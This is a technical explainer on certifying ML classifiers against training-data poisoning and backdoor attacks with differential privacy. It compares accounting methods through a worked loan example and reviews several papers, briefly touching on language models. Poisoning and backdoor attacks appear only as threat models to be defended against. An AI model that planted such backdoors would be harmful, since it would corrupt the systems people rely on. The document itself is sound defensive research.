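Suppose 90% of the bank's models approve our loan applicant and 10% refuse. For simplicity, we treat these shares as exact and the whole training run as a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.05 for one changed record and μ = 0.05R for R changed records. The CIFAR-10 settings in the previous section give a similar μ of about 0.048 per record.

The certificate holds as long as K⁻¹(0.9) > K(0.1), and the certified radius is the largest R for which it holds. The training run and the vote are the same in every calculation below, so any difference in the certified radius comes from the accounting.

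### The exact answer

For a Gaussian mechanism, R changed records can raise a probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ) and lower it to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ). Because Φ is increasing, the certificate compares only what is inside the outer brackets:

Φ⁻¹(p₁) − μ > Φ⁻¹(p₂) + μ

μ < ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ) / 2

For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.2816. Dividing by 0.05 gives 25.6, so the bank can certify 25 changed records. With 25 changes, the approving share stays above 51.3% and the refusing share below 48.7%. With 26, the refusing share could reach 50.7%. By the Neyman–Pearson argument from earlier, some network would reach that share, so certifying 26 requires knowing more about the network.

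### Starting from one pair at δ = 0.00001

With a single (ε, δ) pair, the certificate becomes

e^(−ε)·(0.9 − δ) > e^ε·0.1 + δ

When δ is 0.00001, it barely affects either side of the condition, which reduces to e^(2ε) < 9. The certificate therefore holds only when ε < 1.10.

Mironov's rule gives ε = μ²/2 + 4.80μ, which is 0.98 for four changed records and 1.23 for five, so the certified radius is 4. The exact Gaussian profile gives 0.93 for five records and 1.13 for six, so the certified radius is 5. The sharper conversion rule also gives a radius of 5. Computing ε exactly therefore increases the bank's certified radius by one record, but it is still a fifth of the true radius.

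### Using the Rényi bounds directly

The Hölder bound skips the pair and limits a probability straight from the Rényi bound, which here is αμ²/2 at order α. The logarithm of the upper limit on p is

(α − 1)·μ²/2 − (1 − 1/α)·log(1/p)

Raising the order makes the first term larger, but it also subtracts more through the second. The sum is smallest at α = √(2·log(1/p))/μ, where the upper limit becomes

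K(p) = exp( −( √log(1/p) − μ/√2 )² )

The lower limit is highest at α = 1 + √(2·log(1/p))/μ, and the same algebra gives

K⁻¹(p) = exp( −( √log(1/p) + μ/√2 )² )

Liu and colleagues allow a different function on each side of the certificate, so each side can use its own best order. Comparing the two exponents gives the closed form

μ < ( √log(1/p₂) − √log(1/p₁) ) / √2

For our applicant, the two square roots are 1.517 and 0.325, so μ must stay below 0.843. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16.9, so the radius is 16 changes. At 16 changes, the approving share stays above 45.3% and the refusing share below 40.4%. At 17, the lower limit on the approving share is 42.5% and the upper limit on the refusing share is 43.2%, so the certificate fails.

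Those limits leave some room unused, because with only two classes it is enough to keep the refusing share below one half. That requires

μ < √2·( √log(1/p₂) − √log 2 )

This allows μ up to 0.969, or 19 records. The same shortcut also raises the radius for the pairs, but not for the exact curve, whose two limits already add up to 100%.

### Using every Rényi order, or going through Gaussian DP

The run satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.00125 per record. The bank can apply Chen and colleagues' conversion to Gaussian DP before or after the group rule.

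If the bank applies the group rule first, 19 records have ρ = 0.451, which converts to μ = 1.217, and 20 records have ρ = 0.5, which converts to μ = 1.284. The limit is 1.282, so the radius is 19. If the bank converts first, the 0.05 for one record becomes μ = 0.0627. The group rule then gives μ = 1.253 for 20 records and 1.316 for 21, so the radius is 20.

The best possible conversion, which Riess and colleagues proved optimal, uses the whole profile. For the refusing share to rise from 10% to 50%, the Rényi divergence between a 50–50 vote and a 10–90 vote must be within the bound at every order:

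log( 0.5^α·( 0.1^(1−α) + 0.9^(1−α) ) ) / (α − 1) ≤ αμ²/2

The strictest order is about 1.46, where the left side is 0.777. The prediction therefore cannot change while μ is below 1.032. That limit corresponds to 20.6 changed training examples, which rounds down to a radius of 20.

The next table collects the results. The last column uses the shortcut for two classes.

| Accounting | Largest R, general certificate | Largest R, refusing share kept below half |
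|---|---|---|
| Rényi bounds, Mironov's rule at δ = 0.00001 | 4 | 6 |
| Rényi bounds, sharper rule at δ = 0.00001 | 5 | 7 |
| Exact pair at δ = 0.00001 | 5 | 8 |
| Hölder bound at the best orders | 16 | 19 |
| zCDP, group rule, then Gaussian DP | 19 | 19 |
| zCDP, Gaussian DP, then group rule | 20 | 20 |
| Best possible use of all Rényi orders | 20 | 20 |
| Full curve | 25 | 25 |

### Why the order comes out this way

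The first and second-to-last rows start from the same Rényi profile, but one gives 4 and the other 20. Skipping the conversion to an (ε, δ) pair works much better because of the probabilities involved.

To flip this prediction, an attacker has to raise the probability of refusal from 10% to 50%. For 25 changed records, the exact ε at δ = 0.00001 is about 5.7. This pair allows the probability to rise to 99.7%, while the true limit is 48.7%. The pair's limit is loose because a pair with this δ is accurate only for events with a probability of around one in a million.

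The best Rényi orders differ for the same reason. At the point where the Hölder certificate fails, the best order is 2.54 for the refusing share and 1.54 for the approving share. With the same μ of 0.843, Mironov's rule gives the smallest ε at δ = 0.00001 when the order is 6.7, because ε at a tiny δ depends on rare, very large losses that have little to do with a 90–10 vote. If the bank kept only the bound at order 7, the Hölder certificate would cover 10 records instead of 16. With only the bound at order 2, Mironov's rule would give ε ≈ 12 at δ = 0.00001, compared with 4.4 at the best order.

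Accounting software should therefore keep its low orders even if they never set the published ε. The orders don't need to be finely spaced. With whole-number orders from 2 upwards, the Hölder radii are still 16 and 19, and the best possible conversion still gives 20.

The gap between 20 and 25 has a different cause: the unavoidable loss in converting Rényi bounds, which no choice of order removes.

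### Choosing ε freely

The (ε, δ) guarantees do badly in the table only because δ is fixed at 0.00001. The loss disappears if the bank can choose any point on the exact profile.

For a starting probability p, each point on the profile gives the upper limit e^ε·p + δ(ε), where the Gaussian profile, as before, is

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε·Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Its slope is −e^ε·Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ), since the other terms cancel when one differentiates. The upper limit is therefore lowest where p = Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ), which means

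ε = μ·Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − μ²/2

At this ε, e^ε·p cancels the second term of δ(ε), leaving Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ). Substituting the value of ε gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ), the exact limit.

For 25 changed records and p = 0.1, the best pair is ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.26. It gives 0.1 × 2.27 + 0.26 = 0.487, which matches the exact limit of 48.7%.

The lower bound on the approving share works the same way, except that the best ε is −0.82. The certificate in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* covers this case because it lets ε be any real number. In its form of the condition, each of the two terms is 0.513 for 25 records, and their sum of 1.025 is just above the required 1. If a program computed the profile only for ε ≥ 0 and didn't mirror it to negative ε, the lower bound would be weaker and the radius would drop from 25 to 23.

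At ε = 0, the crudest point on the profile, δ is the most that any probability can move, which is 0.383 for 20 changed records. The approving share then stays above 51.7% and the refusing share below 48.3%, so the prediction cannot change. At 21 records, δ is 0.4004 and the certificate fails by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The radius of 20 records matches that of the best possible conversion from the full RDP profile, although ε = 0 uses no Rényi orders. How the two methods compare depends on the vote. For a 99–1 vote, ε = 0 certifies 26 records and the RDP profile 38, while for a 60–40 vote ε = 0 certifies 5 and the RDP profile 4.

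Liu and colleagues suggest that converting their Rényi bounds to approximate DP, using a rule from Balle and colleagues, might improve their certificates. With δ fixed at 0.00001, the conversion would reduce the radius from 16 to 5. If δ can vary, each converted pair gives a straight line that touches the Hölder curve from above. The lowest line at each p matches the curve, so the conversion alone doesn't increase the radius. Also using each pair's mirror-image line raises the radius to 19, but the bank can get the same radius directly from the Hölder bound.

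### Closer votes and clearer votes

The next table repeats the comparison for other two-class votes. The losing share stays below one half in every column, so the differences come only from the accounting.

| Winning share | Exact pair at δ = 0.00001 | Hölder bound | Best possible use of all Rényi orders | Full curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 90% | 8 | 19 | 20 | 25 |
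| 99% | 18 | 37 | 38 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 26 | 50 | 51 | 61 |

The relative gaps shrink as the vote becomes more one-sided. The (ε, δ) pair certifies a fifth of the true radius at 60% and about two fifths at 99.9%, because the losing share starts out smaller and so closer to the rare events that a small δ describes. The best possible Rényi certificate improves much more slowly, from about 80% of the exact limit on μ to 83%. Even a thousand unanimous models guarantee a winning share of only 99.3%, so the bank would have to train several thousand to reach the last row.

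The general Hölder formula, without the shortcut for two classes, reaches a smaller share of the exact limit as the vote becomes more lopsided, falling from 66% for a 90–10 vote to 59% for a 99.9–0.1 vote. Its lower limit for a nearly unanimous class is about e^(−μ²/2) however close to unanimous the vote is, so extra votes for the winner hardly raise it.

With more than two classes, the shortcut may not help. Suppose the winner of five classes has 60% of the vote and each of the others has 10%. Keeping the losing classes below one half isn't enough, because a class may win with less than half the vote. The full curve certifies the prediction against 15 changed records, the Hölder bound against 11, and the exact pair at δ = 0.00001 against only 4. The threshold on the divergence of the whole vote, which Zheng and colleagues restate, certifies 13.

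### The same steps for noise on test inputs

Researchers had already made this comparison for an attacker who changes the test input instead of the training data. The defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. An attacker who changes the pixels by a vector of length d shifts the centre of the noise by d. The noisy image is then the output of a Gaussian mechanism with μ = d/σ, so multiplying each limit on μ above by σ gives a limit on d.

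The first certificate of this kind came from Lecuyer and colleagues in February 2018. Their method, PixelDP, treats the pixels of one image as the records of a database. It accepts a prediction if

p₁ > e^(2ε)·p₂ + (1 + e^ε)·δ

This rearranges the certificate for a single (ε, δ) pair. The pair comes from the classical rule for Gaussian noise, which the second section showed to be loose. For a 90–10 vote, the best pair is roughly ε = 0.94 and δ = 0.07, which certifies changes of length up to 0.39σ, or 7 records in the bank's case.

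Most of that loss comes from the noise rule, not from approximate DP. Keeping their test but taking δ from the exact Gaussian profile raises the certified length for this vote to 1.05σ.

In September 2018, Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the (ε, δ) pair with Rényi divergences in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. They proved the threshold on the divergence of the whole vote that Zheng and colleagues later restated. Since the divergence between two Gaussians is αd²/(2σ²), the threshold gives a certified length d for each order α, and one picks the order that makes d largest. For a 90–10 vote, this gives 1.03σ at an order of about 1.45.

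With two classes, Li and colleagues' threshold is the same expression as the one-bit divergence used above for the best possible conversion. Their method therefore reached the limit of what Rényi bounds alone can certify for a two-class vote under Gaussian noise, years before Riess and colleagues proved what that limit is.

Li and colleagues also treated Laplace noise with scale λ, where the attacker's budget is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. As the order goes to infinity, their certificate becomes

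−λ·log(1 − p₁ + p₂)

This is 1.61λ for a 90–10 vote. The paper cites a proof that the bound is tight for two classes, so the Rényi route loses nothing here. This is because Laplace noise caps the privacy loss, and the outputs most favourable to the attacker all have exactly the capped loss. As long as the losing share consists only of such outputs, pure differential privacy gives the exact limit.

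The exact answer for Gaussian noise followed in February 2019, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They asked which classifier, among all those that give the winning class at least p₁ of the noisy copies, loses the most when the image moves. It turns out to be a linear one, whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. Its winning share after the change is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), so a two-class prediction is safe while d < σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁). For any number of classes, the certified length is

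(σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

This is the bank's exact formula with d/σ in place of 0.05R. For a 90–10 vote, it gives 1.28σ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger length can be certified from p₁ and p₂ alone, because for any longer change, some classifier with those shares changes its answer. They checked the formula on linear classifiers, whose distance to the boundary can be measured directly, and it returns exactly that distance. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories, their classifier was provably right on 49% of test images for any change of length below 0.5.

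They named the method randomised smoothing instead of PixelDP because their proof doesn't use differential privacy. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) kept the connection. In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, they point out that, apart from what counts as an input, a Rényi bound on a private mechanism and a Rényi bound on a robust classifier are the same definition.

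Dvijotham and colleagues then looked for a method for other kinds of noise. As *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) explains, they bound the attacked distribution's divergences from the original one. They showed that the certificate is tight if it uses every hockey-stick divergence, which amounts to choosing ε freely along the privacy profile. But they found those divergences harder to estimate in general, and used them only for Gaussian noise and Rényi divergences for the rest.

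Certificates for poisoned training data moved from Rényi bounds to the full curve more slowly than certificates for perturbed test images. Liu and colleagues used the Hölder bound in 2023, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* used the full curve in 2026. Noise on a test image is a single Gaussian release, and its curve has a formula. The curve for DP-SGD has no such formula, so an exact certificate required the numerical methods in the previous two sections.

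## Certificates measured on trained models

The radius of 25 for our loan applicant came from a formula and an assumed vote. In an experiment, researchers have to train the models, count the votes and allow for sampling error. They usually report certified accuracy at a radius R, which is the share of test examples that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R.

Ma and colleagues started this line of work in 2019 by bounding an attacker's average success. Liu and colleagues then used differential privacy to certify individual predictions against changed training data, and measured these certificates under both Rényi and approximate differential privacy.

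### Rényi bounds against (ε, δ) pairs

Liu and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18, a larger network, and one other architecture. For each test image, the method counted the votes, computed confidence limits and searched for the largest radius that satisfied the certificate. It abstained if the lower limit for the class with the most votes was below the upper limit for the runner-up.

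The next table gives the median and the largest certified radius over all test images. Bagging, one of the two baselines, trains each model on a small random sample of the data and takes a vote of their predictions.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi bounds, votes | 127, 147 | 89, 147 | 3, 13 |
| Rényi bounds, average scores | 94, 193 | 54, 184 | 3, 17 |
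| (ε, δ) guarantee, votes | 35, 44 | 23, 44 | 0, 2 |
| (ε, δ) guarantee, average scores | 26, 70 | 14, 64 | 0, 8 |
| Bagging | 80, 80 | 57, 80 | 4, 8 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 118, 125 | not reported | 4, 7 |

For certificates based on votes, Rényi bounds gave a median radius 3.6 times as large as the (ε, δ) guarantee did on MNIST and 3.9 times as large on Fashion-MNIST. Most of this difference comes from the accounting. For example, if 1,000 of the bank's models vote unanimously and μ = 0.05 per changed record, the general certificate covers 30 records with the Hölder bound and 12 with the exact (ε, δ) pair at δ = 0.00001, a ratio of 2.5.

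Average scores gave larger maximum radii than votes did, but mostly smaller median radii. A model that gives the winning class a score of 0.6 counts as 1 in the vote but only 0.6 in the average, so the typical image looks less certain under scores. The maximum is probably larger because of the confidence limits. When every model gives almost the same score, a limit that accounts for the small spread can be tighter than the limit for a unanimous vote.

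The abstract reports guarantees more than twice as large as those of earlier methods. This is true of the largest radii on Fashion-MNIST (184 against 80) and CIFAR-10 (17 against 8), but not of the medians. Private training has a median of 127 on MNIST, against 118 for Deep Partition Aggregation, and its median on CIFAR-10 is slightly lower than that of both baselines.

The results also depend on the baseline settings. Deep Partition Aggregation's maximum of 125 changes is what one would expect from about 250 parts, and Levine and Feizi certified more than 500 changes on MNIST by using more parts. Liu and colleagues gave every method the same network architecture for a fair comparison, and they acknowledge that this changed the baselines' relative performance.

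Their most striking comparison is on Fashion-MNIST, where certified accuracy at 80 changed records was 52.21%, against 27.23% for the best baseline. Bagging's certified accuracy is zero beyond 80 changed records.

All the figures for Rényi bounds use the group bound that was too small because it ignored how far several changed records can move one batch. Correcting it shrinks the radii by an amount that depends on how often changed records share a batch. With the CIFAR-10 settings of the 2026 comparison described below, a claimed radius of 100 would fall to about 87. Rényi bounds would still rank above a single pair after a correction of that size, but their narrow lead over Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST might disappear.

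### The number of models limits the radius

The largest radius on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is 147 for Rényi bounds with votes, 80 for bagging and 44 for the (ε, δ) guarantee. The two datasets differ in difficulty, so the matching radii suggest a limit that doesn't depend on the images. Once all the models agree, the evidence can't get stronger.

If n models vote unanimously, the exact binomial lower limit on the probability of that vote is 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. For 1,000 models, this is the 0.993 mentioned earlier. Splitting the 0.1% chance of error among ten classes, to cover them all at once, lowers the limit to 0.991.

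The next table applies this to the bank, with μ = 0.05 per changed record and the refusing share kept below one half.

| Unanimous models | Guaranteed share | Radius, exact pair at δ = 0.00001 | Radius, Hölder bound | Radius, full curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 19 | 39 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 28 | 52 | 63 |

Ten times as much training raises the full curve's limit from 49 records to 63. Better accounting gives a similar gain with much less computation. With the Hölder bound, the bank would need about 5,000 unanimous models to certify the 49 records that the full curve certifies with 1,000.

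Sampling error reduces the radius less when the vote is closer. If 900 of 1,000 models approve the applicant, the lower limit on the approving share is about 87%, and the radius from the full curve falls from 25 to 22.

The confidence level applies to each prediction separately. Across 10,000 test images, a 0.1% chance of error allows up to ten bad confidence limits on average. The same trained models vote on every image, so if the bank draws an unlucky set, several limits may be wrong at once. A bank that wants all its certificates to hold together has to use a stricter confidence level for each one, which lowers the radii a little.

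### The 2026 comparison

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* compares four certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10: the original Rényi group bound, its corrected version, the numerical privacy profile, and Deep Partition Aggregation.

Every model is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. DP-SGD trains it for 8 epochs with noise multiplier 3, clipping threshold 1 and an average batch size of 128. To keep accuracy up, each record's gradient combines 50 randomly altered copies of the image. Deep Partition Aggregation trains a copy of the same pretrained network on each part of the data for up to 400 epochs, with 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 for MNIST.

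The paper plots certified accuracy against the number of changed records and reports an improvement over Rényi accounting. Certified accuracy depends on both the accounting and how well the models agree, so the following radii are all calculated for an image on which 1,000 private models agree unanimously, using the CIFAR-10 settings. The Rényi rows use the Hölder bound and the general certificate, as Liu and colleagues did.

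| Certificate | Radius for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|
| Original Rényi group bound (invalid) | about 32 |
| Corrected Rényi group bound | 4 |
| Rényi bounds computed from the tight group pair | about 30 |
| Numerical privacy profile | about 50 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, 100 parts | 49 |

The corrected Rényi bound is valid but so pessimistic that it makes Rényi accounting look far worse than it is. With an accurate group analysis (third row), Rényi accounting reaches about three fifths of the radius from the full curve. This is close to the ratio between the same two methods in the previous section, so most of the gap between 4 and 50 comes from the group rule, not the choice of privacy definition.

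The original bound comes out at 32, only slightly above the valid 30, because changed records rarely share a batch at these settings.

Deep Partition Aggregation has no sampling error, so its limit of 49 comes only from the number of parts. With 200 parts the limit would be 99, but each model would train on half as much data and the models might agree less often. A private model trains on all the data but loses accuracy to noise. The accounting for both methods is exact, but finding out which does better on a given dataset requires measuring their accuracy.

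The paper repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with 10, 12 and 15 passes and finds that longer training also makes certification worse. This happens because going from 8 passes to 15 multiplies the total μ by √(15/8) ≈ 1.37, which cuts the limit for a unanimous vote from about 50 records to about 36. More passes would have to produce noticeably better votes to make up for that.

The paper's certificates cover the records used in private training but not the ImageNet photographs used to train the starting weights, so they do not protect against an attacker who poisoned ImageNet. Its private models were also trained with Opacus, the library used by three of the four methods in which Wang and colleagues found a leak from the batch-size divisor. If the divisor here also depends on the number of records, an attacker who inserts records has more influence than the privacy accounting allows.

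### Changing the training data and the test image together

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants altered records in the training data and later adds a trigger to the input. For the bank, this would be someone who poisons the loan table and also adjusts the application. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies against both changes together by adding Gaussian noise during training and to the test input.

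For private training the calculation is simple if both parts are close to Gaussian. Suppose R changed records give μ = 0.05R, and a change of length d to the test input under noise of scale σ gives μ = d/σ. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a two-class prediction is safe while

√( (0.05R)² + (d/σ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p₁)

For Deep Partition Aggregation with N parts, the combined trade-off function is (1 − R/N)·f_b( a/(1 − R/N) ), where f_b is the trade-off function of the input noise alone. The prediction is safe if the combined function exceeds one half at a = 1 − p₁.

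Here are the certified radii for a 90–10 vote, with 100 parts for Deep Partition Aggregation:

| Change to the test input | Private training | Deep Partition Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 39 |
| 0.5σ | 23 | 30 |
| σ | 16 | 13 |

Small changes to the test input barely weaken the certificate from private training, because squaring makes a small term negligible next to a larger one. They weaken Deep Partition Aggregation's certificate more, because in the worst case a model trained on a changed part of the data votes for the attacker's class with certainty, and the whole effect of the altered input then falls on the remaining models.

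Adding noise to the test input also brings back sampling error for Deep Partition Aggregation, because the program can no longer enumerate every outcome. But extra samples only require running the existing models on more noisy copies of the input, which takes much less compute than training new models.

The same paper also certifies a weaker attacker, who can't insert or delete records but can alter up to R training images by a small amount each. The trainer adds Gaussian noise with scale 0.2 to the MNIST training images. If an altered image and its original are close together, their noisy versions overlap heavily, and one can pair up the two random draws so that they are usually identical. When they are identical, the attack has had no effect at all. The privacy profile for inserting and removing the altered records therefore shrinks by a factor of

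2Φ( r/(2σ) ) − 1

where r is the length of the change and σ is the scale of the noise. For r = σ the factor is 0.38, and for r = σ/2 it is 0.20.

The proof pairs up the noisy versions of all the altered images at once, so r has to be the length of the combined change. If the attacker moves 16 images by σ/4 each, the combined length is √16 × σ/4 = σ, and the right factor is 0.38. Using the length for one image would give a factor of 0.10 and a certificate stronger than the proof supports. The factor is valid only for ε of zero or more, so a program has to find the profile at negative ε by mirroring, as for the loan applicant.

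In the experiments, this attacker could also move the test image by 0.2, which equals the noise scale. By the calculation above, that alone uses up μ = 1.

### When the attacker controls whole users

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on many users' devices. In each round, a server sends out the current model, some users train it on their own data, and the server averages their updates. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2023) certify this process when k of the users are attackers.

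Attackers in this setting can do more than edit training data. They control their own devices, so they can send the server any update, even one that no data could have produced. The guarantee still holds because the server clips every update to a maximum length and adds noise to the sum. An arbitrary update can't move the sum further than an honest one can. One attacker therefore counts as one changed record, however many training examples they hold.

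The accounting in the main analysis is the coarse kind. Xie and colleagues add up Rényi bounds over the training rounds, state the total as one (ε, δ) pair and extend it to k users with the general group rule. Putting that rule into the certificate and solving for k gives a closed form:

k < log( (p₁ + c)/(p₂ + c) ) / (2ε), where c = δ/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and a 90–10 vote, the right-hand side is 2.2, so the prediction is safe against two malicious users. Using the full curve would give a stronger certificate from the same training run, as it did for the bank.

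Xie and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on MNIST, CIFAR and a set of tweets. Their main finding was that moderately strong privacy improved certified predictions, while very strong privacy made them worse, probably because the noise damaged the models. The formula also accounts for this, since a smaller ε raises the radius and a closer vote lowers it. If halving ε to 0.25 turned the 90–10 vote into a 70–30 vote, the limit would drop from 2.2 to 1.7, and the bank's radius would fall from two users to one. The system also tolerated fewer attackers when users' data differed a lot from each other, for the same reason.

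Their other measure, certified attack inefficacy, extends Ma and colleagues' limit on an attacker's average success. It always improved with stronger privacy, but a useless model can also score well, because an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer fails against a model too noisy to have learned anything. Certified predictions are the better guide for a bank that needs correct decisions.

Xie and colleagues also found that algorithms with the same (ε, δ) guarantee differed in how many attackers they could certify against. For example, clipping each layer's update separately gave different results from clipping the whole update at once. Since the guarantee was the same, the difference must come from the votes.

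### Certifying a policy's reward

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of earlier behaviour. In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) certify both the action such a policy takes in a given state and the average total reward it earns.

They distinguish an attacker who edits individual steps after the data is recorded from one who interferes during collection. Interference can change everything that happens afterwards in the same episode, so the whole episode counts as one changed record. The private training method is DP-SGD for edited steps and an adaptation of a federated learning method for edited episodes.

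The reward certificate needs no comparison between classes. If the total reward lies between 0 and b, and J is the expected reward without an attack, then the expected reward after the attack is at least

e^(−ε)·(J − bδ) under approximate DP

e^(−ε)·( J/b^(1/α) )^(α/(α−1)) under Rényi DP

These are the lower limits K⁻¹ from the certificate for votes, scaled to rewards. The choice of accounting matters here too. Suppose a policy earns 80% of the maximum reward and must keep at least 40% after an attack. With μ = 0.05 per changed record, the exact (ε, δ) pair at δ = 0.00001 guarantees this for up to 3 changed records, the Rényi formula at its best order for up to 13, and the full curve for up to 21.

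In the main result, an attacker who poisons up to 7% of the training data can't cut performance by more than 50%. The earlier method, COPA, reached the same guarantee only up to 0.008% of the data. COPA adapts Deep Partition Aggregation and works only with a fixed list of actions in an environment without randomness, so the new certificates apply to many more problems. They also gave radii five times as large for individual actions.

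The 7% figure warrants caution until someone confirms which group rule produced it. The paper builds on the same outcomes guarantee and training mechanism as the 2023 work by several of the same researchers, and the 2023 group bound fails worst under large-scale poisoning. With batches of 128, for example, changing 7% of the records puts about nine changed records in an average batch, and the true divergence could then be around 80 times what the 2023 bound gives. Once nearly every batch contains a changed record, the 2023 bound stops growing, so it could appear to certify almost any amount of poisoning. These problems don't apply to the 7% result if it uses a different group rule.

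### What a certificate costs

Most of the computation goes into training many models. Training a thousand private models for 8 passes each takes 8,000 passes through the data. The 2026 set-up uses 50 altered copies of every image, which makes this equivalent to 400,000 ordinary passes. Deep Partition Aggregation with 100 parts trains each model for at most 400 passes over 1% of the data, or at most 400 full passes in total. By this count, the private models process about a thousand times as many images to reach a similar limit on the radius.

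The bank only has to train the models once, and can then use them to certify every applicant. The training runs are independent, so they can run in parallel. Liu and colleagues suggest training each model on a subset of the data, which takes fewer steps and so uses less of the privacy budget. The privacy accounting adds little computation to training.

Noise also lowers accuracy, and no accounting method can restore the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the weaker of the two networks that Liu and colleagues trained had a median radius of zero under every method, including bagging, so at least half of the test images had no certificate against even one changed record. The 2026 paper works around this by starting from a network that has already learned general features from public images, but its guarantee does not cover those images.

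Both problems are worse for language models. Hundreds of training runs are feasible for ResNet-18 but not for a large language model trained from scratch. The tweet experiments of Xie and colleagues cover small-scale text classification. For language tasks more broadly, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points to CROWD, a 2024 method by Sun, Sen and Ruan that uses randomised smoothing to certify classifiers against backdoors. It would be more realistic to privately fine-tune many copies of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The certificate would then cover only changes to the fine-tuning data, so the bank would have to trust whoever trained the original model.
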